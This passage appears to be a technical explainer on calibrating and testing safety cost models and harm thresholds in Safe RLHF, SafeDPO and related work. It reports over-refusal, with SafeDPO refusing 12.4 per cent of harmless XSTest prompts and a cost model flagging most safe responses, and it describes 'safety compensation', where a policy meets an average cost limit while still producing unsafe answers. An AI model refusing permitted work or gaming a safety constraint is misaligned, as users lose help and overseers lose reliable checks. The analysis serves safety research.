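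The shifted model from the earlier four-response example gave scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 to responses that 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent of raters called unsafe. The best fit is $a \approx 1.01$ and $b \approx -3.04$, which moves the boundary to a score of 3. The overconfident model gave the same responses scores of −5, −4, 4 and 5. Its boundary was already in the right place, so $b$ is 0, and $a \approx 0.32$ shrinks the scores.

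| Response | Raters saying "unsafe" | Shifted model after Platt scaling | Overconfident model after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Q | 30% | 27% | 22% |
| R | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| S | 90% | 88% | 83% |

The expected calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.03 for the shifted model and from 0.19 to 0.08 for the overconfident one. The fit is worse for the overconfident model because that model puts P and Q too close together relative to the gap between Q and R. Adjusting the two fitted numbers shifts and stretches the whole scale but cannot change the relative sizes of the gaps.

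Isotonic regression can change them. It sorts the labelled responses by score and finds the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that best fit the labels $u_1, \dots, u_n$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) without ever decreasing:

$$\min_{p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - p_i)^2$$

If five responses in order of rising score are labeled safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, the second and third are out of order. The method averages their labels, so the predicted probabilities that the responses are unsafe are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With many raters per response, it would reproduce the true shares for both models in the table exactly.

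Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, recommend this two-step design and prove when it works. A perfect ranker's score is a strictly increasing function of the true probability that a response is unsafe, so each score corresponds to exactly one probability. If the score is also calibrated, 30 per cent of the responses that score 0.3 are unsafe, and because those responses all share one true probability, it must be 0.3. With enough labels, isotonic regression calibrates the scores and so recovers the true probabilities from a perfect ranking.

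Isotonic regression can overfit when there are few labels. Menon and colleagues point out that if the highest-scoring labelled example is positive, the method predicts a probability of 1 for every new example with a higher score. In the five-response example, two unsafe labels at the top would be enough for it to assign a probability of 1 to any higher-scoring response being unsafe. Platt scaling is less flexible but less sensitive to a few labels.

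The two-step design removes some of the conflicts that a combined loss creates. In the dog example, a ranking model can learn the wide gap that the comparisons imply. Platt scaling with $a \approx 0.15$ then shrinks it to the narrower gap that the labels imply, though the same value of $a$ has to suit every pair.

### Why one curve cannot correct every prompt

Menon and colleagues' proof assumes a single ranking of all examples, with a ranking loss that compares every positive example in the dataset with every negative one. A cost model's ranking loss usually compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the score offsets between prompts.

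Scoring B from the carpet and toxic gas example shows the problem, because it gave the two carpet answers scores of 0 and 1 and the two gas answers the same. Any curve that converts scores into probabilities must give a carpet answer and a gas answer with equal scores the same probability. If raters label the carpet answers safe and the gas answers unsafe, the best fit is 50 per cent for all four. Scoring C is worse because it puts the gas answers below the carpet answers. Platt scaling would fit a negative $a$, which would reverse the correct order within each prompt.

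Some real topics differ almost this sharply in their base rates. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected judgments of 13 language models from more than 700 clinicians. They call an answer dangerous if a clinician rated it clearly inadequate for harmlessness or accuracy. By this definition, 89.9 per cent of answers were dangerous for reading electrocardiograms and 38.2 per cent for pathology, but almost none were for general surgery. If a comparison-trained score centred on zero in each specialty, an answer scoring zero would be very likely to be dangerous for electrocardiograms and very unlikely to be for surgery, but a single calibration curve would assign both the same probability.

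A combined loss can do better because the labels train the whole network, which can learn a higher offset for questions about toxic gas than for questions about carpets. The two-step design could also do this if the calibrator took the prompt as input. It might predict $\sigma(a\,s(x,y) + g(x))$, where $g$ is a small network trained on labels. With $a$ held positive, $g$ would shift the scores for each prompt without changing the order of its responses. However, training $g$ would require labels from a wide range of prompts, so the design would lose much of the advantage of a separate calibration step, which is that it needs fewer labels.

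### How many labels a threshold needs

When a single order is reliable, very few labels are enough to place the boundary. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic method for $n$ examples along a line. The learner queries the labels of the two end points. If they match, every example between them must have the same label. If they differ, the learner queries the label of the middle example, keeps the half whose end points have different labels, and repeats. This takes at most $\log_2 n + 2$ labels, or about 12 for a thousand responses and 22 for a million.

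Ranking saves far fewer labels if the order holds only within each prompt. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with six responses each. With one reliable order over all 60,000 responses, finding the boundary between safe and unsafe would take fewer than 20 labels. With a separate order for each prompt, the boundary could fall in any of seven places in each list, so finding it would take up to three labels per prompt, or up to 30,000 in total. Labeling the response ranked most harmful first would often reduce this number, because a "safe" label there means that all six are safe.

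Raters also make mistakes. If each label is right 90 per cent of the time, a search with ten steps has only a 35 per cent chance of getting every step right. A majority vote of five labels at each step raises this to 92 per cent but requires 50 labels.

In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built a similar safeguard into a full learning algorithm. The algorithm sorts the examples using noisy comparisons, divides the sorted list into groups, and searches for the boundary by taking a majority vote over a few labels from each group it checks. They prove that the number of labels needed does not depend on how complex the classifier is. However, when a small share of labels may be wrong in arbitrary ways, the algorithm needs about as many labels and comparisons combined as earlier methods need labels alone, so it is useful mainly when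 comparisons are cheaper than labels.

The ranking has to be very accurate. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, Xu and colleagues' algorithm tolerates comparison errors only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the target error rate requires cutting comparison errors to a quarter. They count a comparison as an error only when it puts a positive and a negative example in the wrong order. Mistakes about which of two unsafe responses is worse do not affect the boundary between safe and unsafe.

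Ranking errors limit how accurately a threshold can separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Without its auxiliary loss, Meta's safety reward model ranked the safe response higher in 93 per cent of pairs containing one safe and one unsafe response. If that figure also held when comparing responses to different prompts, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the two averages would still misclassify about 15 per cent of responses. More labels could help locate the threshold more precisely but could not reduce that error.

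A threshold also gives less information than a calibrated probability. If 30 per cent of verdicts at one score level are "unsafe", estimating that share with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 84 labels at that level alone. The theory of binary search therefore shows how to place a zero point with few labels, but not how to learn the probability of an "unsafe" verdict at a cost of −0.85.

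### Labels without a cost model

A developer who only wants a safer policy may not need a cost model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs. Each of their pairs records which response is more helpful, and each response has a safety label. Before training, they edit the pairs by a simple rule:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Treatment |
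|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap them, so that DPO prefers the safe response |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair |

In Safe RLHF's serial killer example, the response with advice was more helpful but unsafe, so the rule would mark the refusal as preferred. SafeDPO, which never uses rankings of harm, would drop the two toxic gas answers and keep the carpet answers in order of helpfulness.

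The rule follows from treating the reward of every unsafe response as minus infinity, which makes the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the optimal policy zero for those responses. Any safe response is then preferred to any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is, which justifies the swap. The proof assumes that the original model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt. The guarantee holds only at the ideal optimum, so a real training run can still leave unsafe responses with some probability. Kim and colleagues therefore add an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart, although the method removed most unsafe responses without it.

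The SafeDPO researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from a public Safe RLHF dataset. The unified Beaver cost model rated about 97 per cent of its responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated 100 per cent harmless. The 97 per cent figure counts responses with a cost of zero or less, so it still depends on the zero point of a cost model trained with a combined loss. Five human annotators judged two responses to each of 100 questions. They rated 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2 per cent for Safe RLHF and 43 per cent for the model before preference training. SafeDPO and Safe RLHF had nearly identical helpfulness scores, at 0.499 and 0.497.

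With 200 responses per method, a one-point difference in safety could easily be due to chance. The result still weakens the case for harm rankings, because Safe RLHF used them and had no visible advantage. But the two methods also train the policy differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rankings.

SafeDPO did less well on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble dangerous requests, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

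| Training method | Safe prompts refused | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, keeping only pairs whose preferred response is safe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The second row shows that, besides discarding bad examples, training had to include pairs that taught the policy to prefer a safe response over a more helpful unsafe one. The table is also relevant to the worry that harm rankings reward needless caution. DPO trained only on harmlessness rankings fully or partly refused 10 of the 250 safe prompts, while SafeDPO, which used no such rankings, refused 31. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to its strict ban on unsafe responses. The test counted only refusals, so it would miss answers that became vaguer or filled up with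 warnings.

Dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe also discards information about severity. If the policy still produces unsafe answers, its preference training will not have taught it to choose less dangerous ones. A dataset with the same mix as Safe RLHF's first round would lose 44 per cent of its pairs this way.

SafeDPO also gives the developer no usable harm score for new responses, because the implied reward of a DPO-trained policy has no fixed zero for a filter to use. Elhassan and colleagues made a similar edit to their clinical comparisons. They reversed a clinician's preference when the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. The new scores give safety more weight in ranking the 13 language models, but they have no fixed zero either.

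## Whether the zero point holds on new data

Harm filters and training constraints apply a cost model to unlabelled responses, so its zero point is useful there only if it still separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

### What a proper test would measure

Ranking accuracy or the area under the ROC curve shows whether the model still orders responses correctly. Checking the boundary requires two error rates: the share of safe responses that score above zero and the share of unsafe responses that score below it. A calibration curve plots the observed share of unsafe responses against the predicted probability, so it checks every score level instead of only zero.

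Each measure is needed on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If the error rates change on unfamiliar prompts but the order gets no worse, a developer may be able to fix the model by moving the threshold. If the order also gets worse, moving the threshold won't fully fix it.

Published studies cover different parts of this test. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the collection of response pairs that Yuan and colleagues later used, and tested Safe RLHF's first-round cost model on it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2.

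| Study | Order | Errors on each side of the boundary | Calibration | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | Total accuracy only | No | Familiar |
| Touvron and colleagues | Yes | Missed unsafe responses only | Average score against quality ratings | Familiar |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | No | Complete for one test | No | Both |
| Lambert and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Unfamiliar |
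| Thies and colleagues | Yes | No | For choices among responses, not for labels | Unfamiliar |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | One combined measure | Yes | Both |

### The Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 new prompts

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the most direct test of Safe RLHF's zero point. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts from their test collection, which mixes ordinary questions with role-play, indirect requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Safe RLHF's policy and the researchers' own policy both answered every prompt. Safe RLHF's cost model and the researchers' label-trained classifier then judged the responses, and human experts reviewed the same responses. The paper gives the experts' verdicts only for responses that a cost model passed as safe.

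| Policy that wrote the responses | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | Classifier | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Classifier | 898 | 842 | 56 |

When the Safe RLHF cost model classified a response as safe, it was usually right, but it classified very few that way. Experts confirmed at least 714 safe responses from the Safe RLHF policy, and the cost model classified only 86 safe ones correctly, so it flagged at least 88 per cent of the safe responses as unsafe. It also flagged at least 74 per cent of the other policy's safe responses.

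These counts don't show whether the cost model still ordered the responses correctly. Experts found 72 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses unsafe and confirmed 714 as safe, so between 72 and 286 were unsafe. If 286 were unsafe, the cost model passed 12 per cent of safe responses and 3 per cent of unsafe ones, so its scores carried some information. If only 72 were unsafe, it passed 9 per cent of safe responses and 11 per cent of unsafe ones, which is no better than chance at that threshold.

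An appendix has a more complete test on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The 44 responses it passed were all safe, which would be extremely unlikely if its scores were unrelated to the labels. If the scores of safe and unsafe responses follow bell curves with equal spread, this result implies an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 or more. The same assumption gives about 0.7 at best for the Safe RLHF policy's responses to the new prompts. So the boundary seems badly placed in both tests, and the ordering seems worse on the new prompts. But the second estimate depends on only eight unsafe responses that the model passed, and the experts who labelled the new responses followed a different rule.

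### Reasons to doubt the size of the error

The appendix result is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It implies that the sign of the cost matched 57.8 per cent of the labels, but Dai and colleagues reported at least 84.5 per cent agreement for each of their cost models. In the SafeDPO experiments, the unified Beaver cost model classified as safe about 97 per cent of SafeDPO's responses, nearly all of which were safe. A cost model that flags nine in ten safe responses could hardly have produced either result.

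The threshold is one possible explanation, because *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does not state which threshold it applied to Safe RLHF's scores. Safe RLHF costs can be any real number, but every Safe RLHF score printed in the paper's examples lies between 0.586 and 0.985. These scores are probably costs passed through the logistic function, in which case the correct threshold is 0.5. A lower threshold would flag too many safe responses.

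The error may have arisen because the researchers used a different version of the cost model or gave it text in a different format from its training data. An accidentally reversed sign is not a plausible explanation, since the model would then have classified many unsafe responses as safe in the appendix test. The researchers say their released files include scored prompt-response pairs. Computing the area under the curve and the best threshold from those scores would show how much of the error comes from the boundary.

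The difference in labelling rules probably explains less. The strict rule on misuse in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* should have made its experts reject more responses. Safe RLHF's rule is broader in other ways, covering lying and divisive political topics, so its raters might have rejected some responses that the experts accepted. But this cannot explain the false alarms on Safe RLHF's test data, because those labels came from the original dataset.

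The researchers were also comparing a rival method with their own. After they retrained their own classifier on Safe RLHF's training data, it passed 444 of the 466 safe responses and caught 526 of the 534 unsafe ones in the same appendix test. As with Safe RLHF's own first-round result, this 97 per cent accuracy may reflect clean labels or an easy test.

### XSTest and the keyword examples

The researchers also used XSTest. Their score gives its safe prompts more weight than its unsafe ones:

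$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \frac{\text{correct on safe prompts}}{250} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{correct on unsafe prompts}}{200}$$

| Judge | Safe RLHF policy's responses | *Certifiable Safe RLHF* policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Classifier | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Human experts | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The score of 0.07 comes from 18 correct judgments on safe prompts and 14 on unsafe ones. "Correct" seems to mean that the judge accepted an answer to a safe prompt or a refusal of an unsafe one. If it meant detecting a harmful response to an unsafe prompt, a model that flags nearly everything should have done well on those prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted about 7 per cent of the answers to safe prompts and about 7 per cent of the refusals of unsafe ones.

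On this reading, the test measures only false alarms, and a cost model that accepted every response would get a perfect score. The classifier scored higher than the human experts because it accepted more responses than they did, 12 more from one policy and 18 more from the other, so its higher scores are not evidence of better judgment.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the false alarms to keywords such as "killing" and "poison". The table gives some of its examples.

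| Request | Response | Safe RLHF score |
|---|---|---|
| Good ways of killing time at the airport | Suggests reading, games and people-watching | 0.586 |
| How forensic investigators detect poison | Describes laboratory tests | 0.598 |
| How to crush the competition at a bake sale | Gives baking and advertising tips | 0.724 |
| How fictional citizens could smuggle information past surveillance | Suggests secret codes and encrypted networks | 0.839 |
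| Where to commit a murder | Refuses and suggests seeking help | 0.985 |

If these are logistic scores, the correct threshold of 0.5 would flag all five responses. A higher threshold would accept the airport, poison and bake sale answers. But no threshold could accept the murder refusal and reject the surveillance answer, which has a human label of unsafe in the paper. Under the paper's rule, these two responses are therefore in the wrong order, though many people would accept the surveillance answer as harmless advice for a novelist. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

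### Ordering on RewardBench

RewardBench (Lambert et al.) tests only the order of two responses' scores, not whether each score falls on the right side of zero. It counts a pair as correct when a model scores the better response higher, or presumably lower for a cost model. The first-round Beaver cost model got 81.8 per cent of the 740 safety pairs right, compared with 92.2 per cent for the best model in the paper and 50 per cent for guessing. Beaver's helpfulness reward model got only 29.4 per cent right, as one would expect from a model that learned to prefer helpful answers even when they are dangerous.

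The safety pairs also give some evidence about the keyword explanation. The better response is a refusal in 490 of them and an answer in the other 250, which use XSTest's safe prompts, harmless questions that contain alarming words. A model that always scored refusals higher would be correct on 66 per cent of all the pairs. The cost model was correct on 81.8 per cent, so it must have ranked the answer higher in at least 115 of the 250 XSTest pairs, or 46 per cent.

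In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 7 per cent of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to the same 250 prompts. The responses were different, and the version of the cost model may have been too. Still, the two results are consistent with a cost model that ranks responses to a prompt reasonably well but gives nearly all of them a cost above zero. RewardBench could not have detected that problem, because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

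### Calibration of reward models

Thies and colleagues measured a kind of calibration that also ignores the zero point. RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four responses to each prompt. The researchers turned the four scores $r_1, \dots, r_4$ into probabilities that each response is the best:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(r_j)}$$

If one of four responses scores 2 and the other three score 0, the model predicts a 71 per cent chance that the first is best. The model is calibrated if responses given a 71 per cent chance are best about 71 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so this test can't detect a shift in the zero point. It can detect overconfidence, because doubling the scores raises the prediction to 95 per cent.

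Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy were usually better calibrated. The correlation was strongest in the safety category and the category that tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that responses can be more or less correct on safety, so a model's confidence can track their quality, while a small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

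This gives some reason to hope that, with a combined loss, better ranking brings more accurate gaps between scores. It doesn't show whether a cost of zero corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of an "unsafe" label. Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be perfectly calibrated on every pairwise comparison and still give badly calibrated probabilities for complete rankings. Developers therefore have to check calibration for the particular judgment they intend to use.

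### Calibration of safety classifiers

Jiang and colleagues measured calibration against safe-or-unsafe labels, which is closer to the calibration required of a cost model. They compared their configurable reward model, which takes the safety rules as text input, with seven other models on several datasets. Four of the seven reason before giving a verdict, and the table below covers the other three. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma are safety classifiers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a general language model.

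The configurable model's training data included BeaverTails but not CoSApien, which has 200 prompts and unusual sets of rules for particular organisations. A game developer's rules, for instance, allow blood and dead bodies but ban severed limbs. In the table, the first number is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model separates safe and unsafe responses better. The second is a smoothed expected calibration error, where lower is better.

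| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.916 / 0.119 | 0.953 / 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.879 / 0.092 | 0.925 / 0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.885 / 0.144 | 0.973 / 0.169 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.965 / 0.017 | 0.987 / 0.076 |

All four models in the table separated safe from unsafe responses better on CoSApien but were worse calibrated. The configurable model's calibration error was more than four times as large. A developer who checked only the separation would have concluded that the model worked better under the new rules. Three of the models that reason first were worse on CoSApien in both calibration and separation.

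The area under the precision-recall curve tends to rise with the share of unsafe responses, so its values are not strictly comparable between datasets. With only 200 responses, chance adds to the measured calibration error. But chance would affect every model, and the configurable model still had less than half the error of the others on CoSApien.

Varied labels may matter more than ranking for keeping scores calibrated under unfamiliar rules, although Jiang and colleagues credit calibration mostly to the pairs of stricter and looser rules. When they removed the training examples with invented harm categories, calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.049 on BeaverTails and from 0.076 to 0.123 on CoSApien. Removing the rule pairs as well raised it only a little further, to 0.056 and 0.141. On WildGuardMix, another dataset that the model trained on, the invented categories made calibration worse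 and the rule pairs improved it.

Another experiment shows that a ranking term can harm calibration on new data. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, with different values of the margin $m$. A larger $m$ makes the ranking loss push the scores under stricter and looser rules further apart.

| Margin | Calibration error, BeaverTails | Calibration error, CoSApien |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
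| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.145 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 made no difference on BeaverTails but increased the error on CoSApien by almost half. A developer who chose the margin by testing only on familiar data would have missed this increase. The main model uses a margin of zero. Safe RLHF has no such margin, but giving its ranking term more weight could have a similar effect, since that would also favour wide gaps over accurate labels. These results don't show how large that effect would be, because Safe RLHF compares two responses under one rule rather than one response under two rules.

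### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose that a cost model is perfectly calibrated on its training data, where a share $\pi_{\text{old}}$ of responses is unsafe. It then moves to a setting where the share is $\pi_{\text{new}}$, but safe and unsafe responses each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a response is unsafe become

$$\text{logit}\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{unsafe} \mid C) = C + \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

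In Safe RLHF's data, 51 per cent of labels were "unsafe" in the first round and 11 per cent in the third. The correction is therefore about −2.1. A response with a cost of zero would have a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe with the first round's mix of labels, but an 11 per cent chance with the third round's. With the third round's mix, a response would have a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe at a cost of 2.1.

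The order of the responses and the error rates on either side of zero stay the same. If the model catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, it does so in both settings. But the share of flagged responses that are unsafe falls from 90 to 53 per cent, so the error rates cannot replace a calibration curve.

A developer can correct this kind of failure by adding one constant to all the costs, if they can estimate the new share of unsafe responses from a small labelled sample. But that share is rarely the only thing that changes. Safe RLHF's later rounds also brought unsafe responses that were harder to recognise, and adding a constant does not help with those.

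The correction also would not explain all of the false alarms in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Between 7 and 29 per cent of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to the 1,000 prompts were unsafe, so the right threshold for a cost model calibrated on the first-round mix would be between 0.72 and 0.93 on the logistic scale. The airport and poison answers would then count as safe, but the murder refusal, at 0.985, would still count as unsafe.

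### When a prompt has no labelled neighbours

The cost can be split into a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that distinguishes its responses:

$$C(x,y) = f(x) + g(x,y)$$

Comparisons within a prompt train only $g$. Labels also constrain $f$, but only on the prompts where they appear and on similar ones. For an unfamiliar topic, the network extrapolates $f$ from features such as vocabulary. If most training prompts about killing came with unsafe responses, $f$ may be high for any prompt that contains the word "killing". The cost model could then score both a good and a bad answer about killing time at an airport above zero, while still ordering them correctly.

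Three example refusals in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* fit this account. They use similar words to decline requests about executing a person, buying cannabis and finding a place to commit a murder, but their scores are 0.794, 0.833 and 0.985. If those are logistic scores, the underlying costs are about 1.3, 1.6 and 4.2. Since the responses are so alike, much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Three selected examples are weak evidence, but a developer could easily test the idea by attaching the same short refusal to thousands of prompts and scoring each pair. Under Safe RLHF's rule the refusals are safe, so every cost should be below zero. Topics with costs above zero would have a misplaced offset.

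The problem can be worse when a whole type of prompt has no absolute labels, as with the general conversations in Yuan and colleagues' training data. Testing their model's zero point on mathematics would give a developer little reason to trust it in conversation.

Unlike a change in the overall mix, this failure needs a different correction for each topic.

### When the safety rule changes

When a developer changes the rule for what counts as unsafe, moving the threshold without retraining the cost model may not help. Suppose a summary of the abortion debate and instructions for picking a lock both have a cost of 2.2, and the developer then decides to allow political discussion. Any threshold that allows the summary also allows the instructions.

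Jiang and colleagues report that fixed classifiers can adapt poorly to new rules. On DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.131 and ShieldGemma 0.382. F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Both classifiers scored about 0.95 on WildGuardMix, which uses more conventional harm categories. The configurable model reached 0.758 on DynaBench, only slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 0.734 without special training as a safety classifier. The two datasets differ in their conversations as well as their rules, so the fixed classifiers' lower scores on DynaBench are not purely an effect of the rule change.

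A second experiment changed only the rules given to the configurable model, using BeaverTails responses that each violated a single category. The model flagged 84 per cent of the responses when the rules included the violated category, and still flagged 72 per cent when they omitted it. It flagged 14 per cent when a statement allowing such content replaced the category.

The model had evidently kept much of the safety standard from its training data, and leaving out a rule was not enough to override it. A developer who deletes a rule against political discussion may therefore see little change. In a related test on 57 responses about controversial topics, the model flagged 89 per cent when the rules banned the content, 2 per cent when they expressly allowed it, and 21 per cent when they contained both statements.

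## What happens when policy training relies on the zero point

A filter applies a cost model to existing responses. Policy training also changes the responses, because the policy learns to produce whatever the cost model scores as safe, even where raters would disagree.

### From a rule for every response to a limit on the average

Dai and colleagues start from a strict rule. The policy should be as helpful as possible while every response it can give has a cost of zero or less:

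$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt and response}$$

Here $R$ is the score from the helpfulness reward model and $\theta$ is the policy's weights. Even with a perfectly calibrated cost model, a policy could satisfy this rule with responses that nearly half of raters would label "unsafe", because a cost of zero means a 50 per cent chance of that label. A limit of −3 on every response would keep that chance below 5 per cent.

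Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every possible response, because it only ever sees samples. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le b$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit $b$. The policy trains on helpfulness with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ and on low cost with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the multiplier changes as training goes on:

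$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar{C}_k - b\big)$$

Here $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when it is below, which gives helpfulness more weight. In the second round, $\lambda$ started at 0.5, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. An average cost of 2 would be 5 points too high, and one update would raise $\lambda$ from 0.50 to 0.55. The percentage change is roughly proportional to $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ had shrunk to 0.01, the same excess would raise it by only 0.2 per cent. Training would therefore react slowly to a new violation after a long safe period.

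The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third, so training used the learned zero as the limit only in the first round. Dai and colleagues say the limit controls how often the policy produces harmful responses, but they don't explain how they chose −3.

The zero point also affects training less than one might expect from the constraint. In principle, adding a constant to every cost does not change which response the policy favours. It affects only the multiplier, and adding 3 to every cost affects the multiplier exactly as lowering the limit by 3 would. A developer who notices that the zero is off by a constant can therefore correct for it by changing the limit.

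When training limits the average cost, zero-point errors that differ between prompts can cancel out. The policy does not choose its prompts, so per-prompt offsets only add a fixed amount to the average. In the carpet and toxic gas example, scoring C gives both carpet answers 5 points more than scoring A does, and both gas answers 5 points less. If training uses the two prompts equally often, every policy has the same average cost under either scoring. Training would therefore produce the same policy whether it used scoring A, which puts the gas recipes above zero, or scoring C, which puts them below. A limit on the average doesn't require a correct zero for each prompt, and having one doesn't improve the result.

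### The fall in harmful responses

Raters judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure for the resulting model, Beaver-v3, was 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3 also scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89 and 80 per cent. Since helpfulness improved, the policy evidently did not become safer just by refusing everything.

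This is good evidence that lower costs usually meant less harm, but not that the costs were calibrated, because a policy can improve this much with a misplaced zero. If the real boundary between safe and unsafe were at a cost of −2, a limit of −3 on the average would still push the policy towards safe responses. Overconfident probabilities would not have prevented the improvement either, as long as lower costs still usually meant less harm. Each round also used new prompts, new labels and a new cost model, so the final figure doesn't test any one zero point.

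One of the paper's observations bears more directly on the zero point. The unified cost model placed Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly on either side of zero, which is close to the raters' figure of 53 per cent harmful. But errors in opposite directions would cancel out in this comparison, and the unified model had been trained on labelled responses from Alpaca-7B. The comparison would be more informative for Beaver-v3, but Dai and colleagues do not report the share of its responses above zero.

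The Safe RLHF paper also compares the changing multiplier with a fixed weight on cost, which does not use the zero point. It trains policies on $R - \nu C$ for seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4. Letting the weight on safety respond to the average cost therefore seems to help. These results don't show whether the cost limit has to match the boundary between safe and unsafe. A limit of 2 or −2 in the first round might have worked as well as 0, but the paper does not report that comparison.

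### A safe average with unsafe responses

A policy can have an average cost below the limit and still produce many unsafe responses. The table shows three invented policies. The last column gives the average of $\sigma(C)$, the predicted probability that a response is labeled "unsafe".

| Costs of the policy's responses | Average cost | Share above zero | Average probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
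| 90% at −6, 10% at +4 | −5.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% at −20, 80% at +1 | −3.2 | 80% | 58% |
| All at −2.5 | −2.5 | 0% | 8% |

The policies in the top two rows satisfy even the stricter limit of −3, although the cost model scores 10 and 80 per cent of their responses as unsafe. The policy in the bottom row violates that limit even though none of its responses scores above zero. Very low costs on harmless prompts can offset high costs elsewhere, and a policy can get those low costs by making answers that were already safe even more cautious.

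Peng and colleagues called this problem "safety compensation" in 2024, when they proposed a method called Rectified Policy Optimization. It replaces the limit on the overall average with a limit for each prompt. In outline, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_y[C(x,y)] - b\big)\Big]$$

Costs below the limit count as zero, so they can't offset a violation on another prompt. If 90 per cent of prompts had an average cost of −6 and the rest had +4, the overall average would be −5, which meets a limit of 0, but this penalty would be $0.4\lambda$.

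The stricter rule needs a better cost model because it applies the zero point to each prompt separately. Under scoring C, it would penalise the carpet advice but not the gas recipes. An average limit at least treats scoring A and scoring C the same. A developer who suspects that the offsets are wrong for some topics therefore has a reason to distrust both rules, since an average limit lets safe responses compensate for unsafe ones and the stricter rule may penalise responses to the wrong prompts.

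*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but takes the average first:

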